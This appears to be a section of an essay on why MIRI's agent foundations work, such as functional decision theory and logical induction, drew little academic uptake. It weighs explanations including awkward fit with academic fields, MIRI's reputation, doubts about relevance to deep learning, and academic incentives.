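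Many philosophers also think FDT is wrong. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill calls it a "promissory note", because its advice depends on an account of impossible suppositions that nobody has supplied. He also objects that its advice can change abruptly for no good reason. In one version of Newcomb's problem, a gene both makes people likely to take one box and causes money to be in the opaque box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. If an agent instead reads the gene and decides whether to put in the money, FDT's defenders will presumably want to recommend one box. MacAskill imagines making this agent gradually less sophisticated, until it barely understands what it is doing. At some point FDT's advice must flip, although almost nothing has changed. Demski replied that FDT's vagueness was partly deliberate, because MIRI meant the name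 to cover several related theories.

Philosophers do write in journals about ideas they think are wrong. Gallow and Thorstad rejected most of the argument about power-seeking, and their objections helped to create a literature on it. Schwarz and MacAskill criticized FDT in posts instead, possibly because no journal had yet published a defense of it, whereas Bostrom had published his argument about power-seeking in an academic journal.

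Some authors never offered their work to a journal or conference. Transformer lists three reasons that David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says he hears from safety researchers outside universities: they already work with everyone they want to talk to, don't know how to write machine-learning papers, and are too busy. Not submitting work best explains the case of ontological crises, since de Blanc's paper seems to have had neither an academic venue nor outside readers. *Embedded Agency* counts against this explanation because it found academic readers without a journal. The explanation also doesn't fit the reception of FDT, because Yudkowsky and Soares submitted their paper and revised it. MIRI's nondisclosure policy came too late to explain most of these cases.

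Another obstacle is that some of the problems belong to no single subfield. Soares wrote that MIRI's problems are "often an awkward fit for academia", and that this was part of the reason for having a nonprofit work on them. He expected Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers to respond to *Inductive Coherence* much as the IJCAI conference reviewers had, finding the mathematics correct but not quite understanding the problem or the purpose of the result. The two outside reviews were close to this prediction.

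FDT looks like a counterexample, because philosophers had debated Newcomb's problem for almost fifty years before the longer paper appeared, but it may partly fit the explanation. MacAskill argues that FDT is "not playing the same game" as its rivals, because its defenders mostly ask which procedure an agent should run, while the rivals assess acts. He praises the rationalist community for asking what sort of agent to be, a question he thinks academic decision theorists neglect.

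The off-switch game shows that researchers can sometimes solve the problem of fit themselves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recast MIRI's shutdown problem in familiar terms, and others could then use their model without first solving an open problem. Others have also built on causal influence diagrams, FairBot and reflective oracles, which were likewise ready to use. By contrast, FDT still lacks a general method for calculating what it recommends, and de Blanc's method works only for small models. Whether an idea is ready for others to use is probably the most useful distinction among the eight, although eight cases are too few to test a pattern found in those same cases.

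### Explanations that rest mostly on participants' word

Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that MIRI often communicated in "relatively idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways". It believed this had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem of giving AI the right values. Some had also become reluctant to work on AI risk for fear of being associated with MIRI. Open Philanthropy also mentioned unprofessional behavior by MIRI staff, but gave no examples on its grant page. Academics have described a similar distrust of the wider community. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that this distrust resembled the suspicion people feel toward someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

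The two FDT papers offer some support for this explanation. The one a journal accepted had a university philosopher as an author and the rejected one did not, but the papers also made different claims. Schwarz is unlikely to have been prejudiced, since his post calls many of Yudkowsky's forum posts "gems", although the editors may have felt differently. Critch is a stronger counterexample, because he published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* with MIRI as his only affiliation. Reputation could still have discouraged people from reading or citing MIRI's work, but publication records don't show whether it did.

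Doubts about the research's relevance to deep learning come up mainly among people who fund or do safety research. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers wanted to know whether a particular system was reasoning well now, and not just in the limit. The adviser cited double Q-learning as a model of good research. Q-learning, a popular way of training AI systems by trial and error, tends to overestimate future rewards. Researchers found a correction and then showed that it improved deep-learning systems. Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile, but expected machine-learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, also takes a "really, really skeptical" view of abstract work on decision theory as a route to safe AI.

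Doubts about whether agent foundations research applies to neural networks probably affected MIRI's funding, and they may have made machine-learning researchers less interested in logical induction. They can't explain why philosophers rejected FDT, since Schwarz and MacAskill never raise that question about it. AI conferences don't require deep learning, since AAAI accepted the theorems by Cooper and colleagues.

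### Whether academics can judge this work

MIRI's defenders can reply that poor uptake is due more to academia than to the ideas. In an email that Soares quotes, Yudkowsky describes academics as "competing in an inexploitable market to look impressive" and so choosing problems that let them produce difficult proofs. Soares claimed that MIRI had found its most interesting results by looking for problems that did not suit established methods. On this view, universities reward small contributions to familiar debates, and an outsider with a different aim should expect little credit.

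The record partly supports the idea that academic incentives favor modest contributions. The *Journal of Philosophy* accepted the less ambitious of the two FDT papers, and Gallow and Thorstad criticized an argument that was already well known. But modest claims are also easier to support, so careful referees would favor them even if the incentives were perfect. Academics do sometimes reward more ambitious work. Economists built new models of unawareness after Dekel and colleagues proved that the standard ones ruled it out. The proof used models that its readers already accepted, which may matter more than the size of the claim.

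The second part of the defense is that understanding this research takes longer than most reviewers can spend. Soares said it was "really difficult" to pass on the intuitions behind MIRI's choice of problems. Open Philanthropy noticed that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. This gives the defense some support, but Christiano had also collaborated with MIRI, and people tend to spend more time on subjects they already find promising. Dewey remained skeptical of most of the agenda after studying it at length.

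If a lack of time were the main obstacle, scholars should come to value the work more as they get to know it. Reflective oracles are some evidence that this can happen, since Meulemans and colleagues took them up ten years after they first appeared. FDT has had less success. In 2020 a reader sent Schwarz a popular forum reply to his criticism, which argued that a person facing blackmail can't tell whether she is real or a hypothetical version of herself whose response the blackmailer is considering. Schwarz thought he understood the point but found no argument in the reply that this should affect what she does. Kocurek worked through FDT's logic in detail and is still a causal decision theorist.
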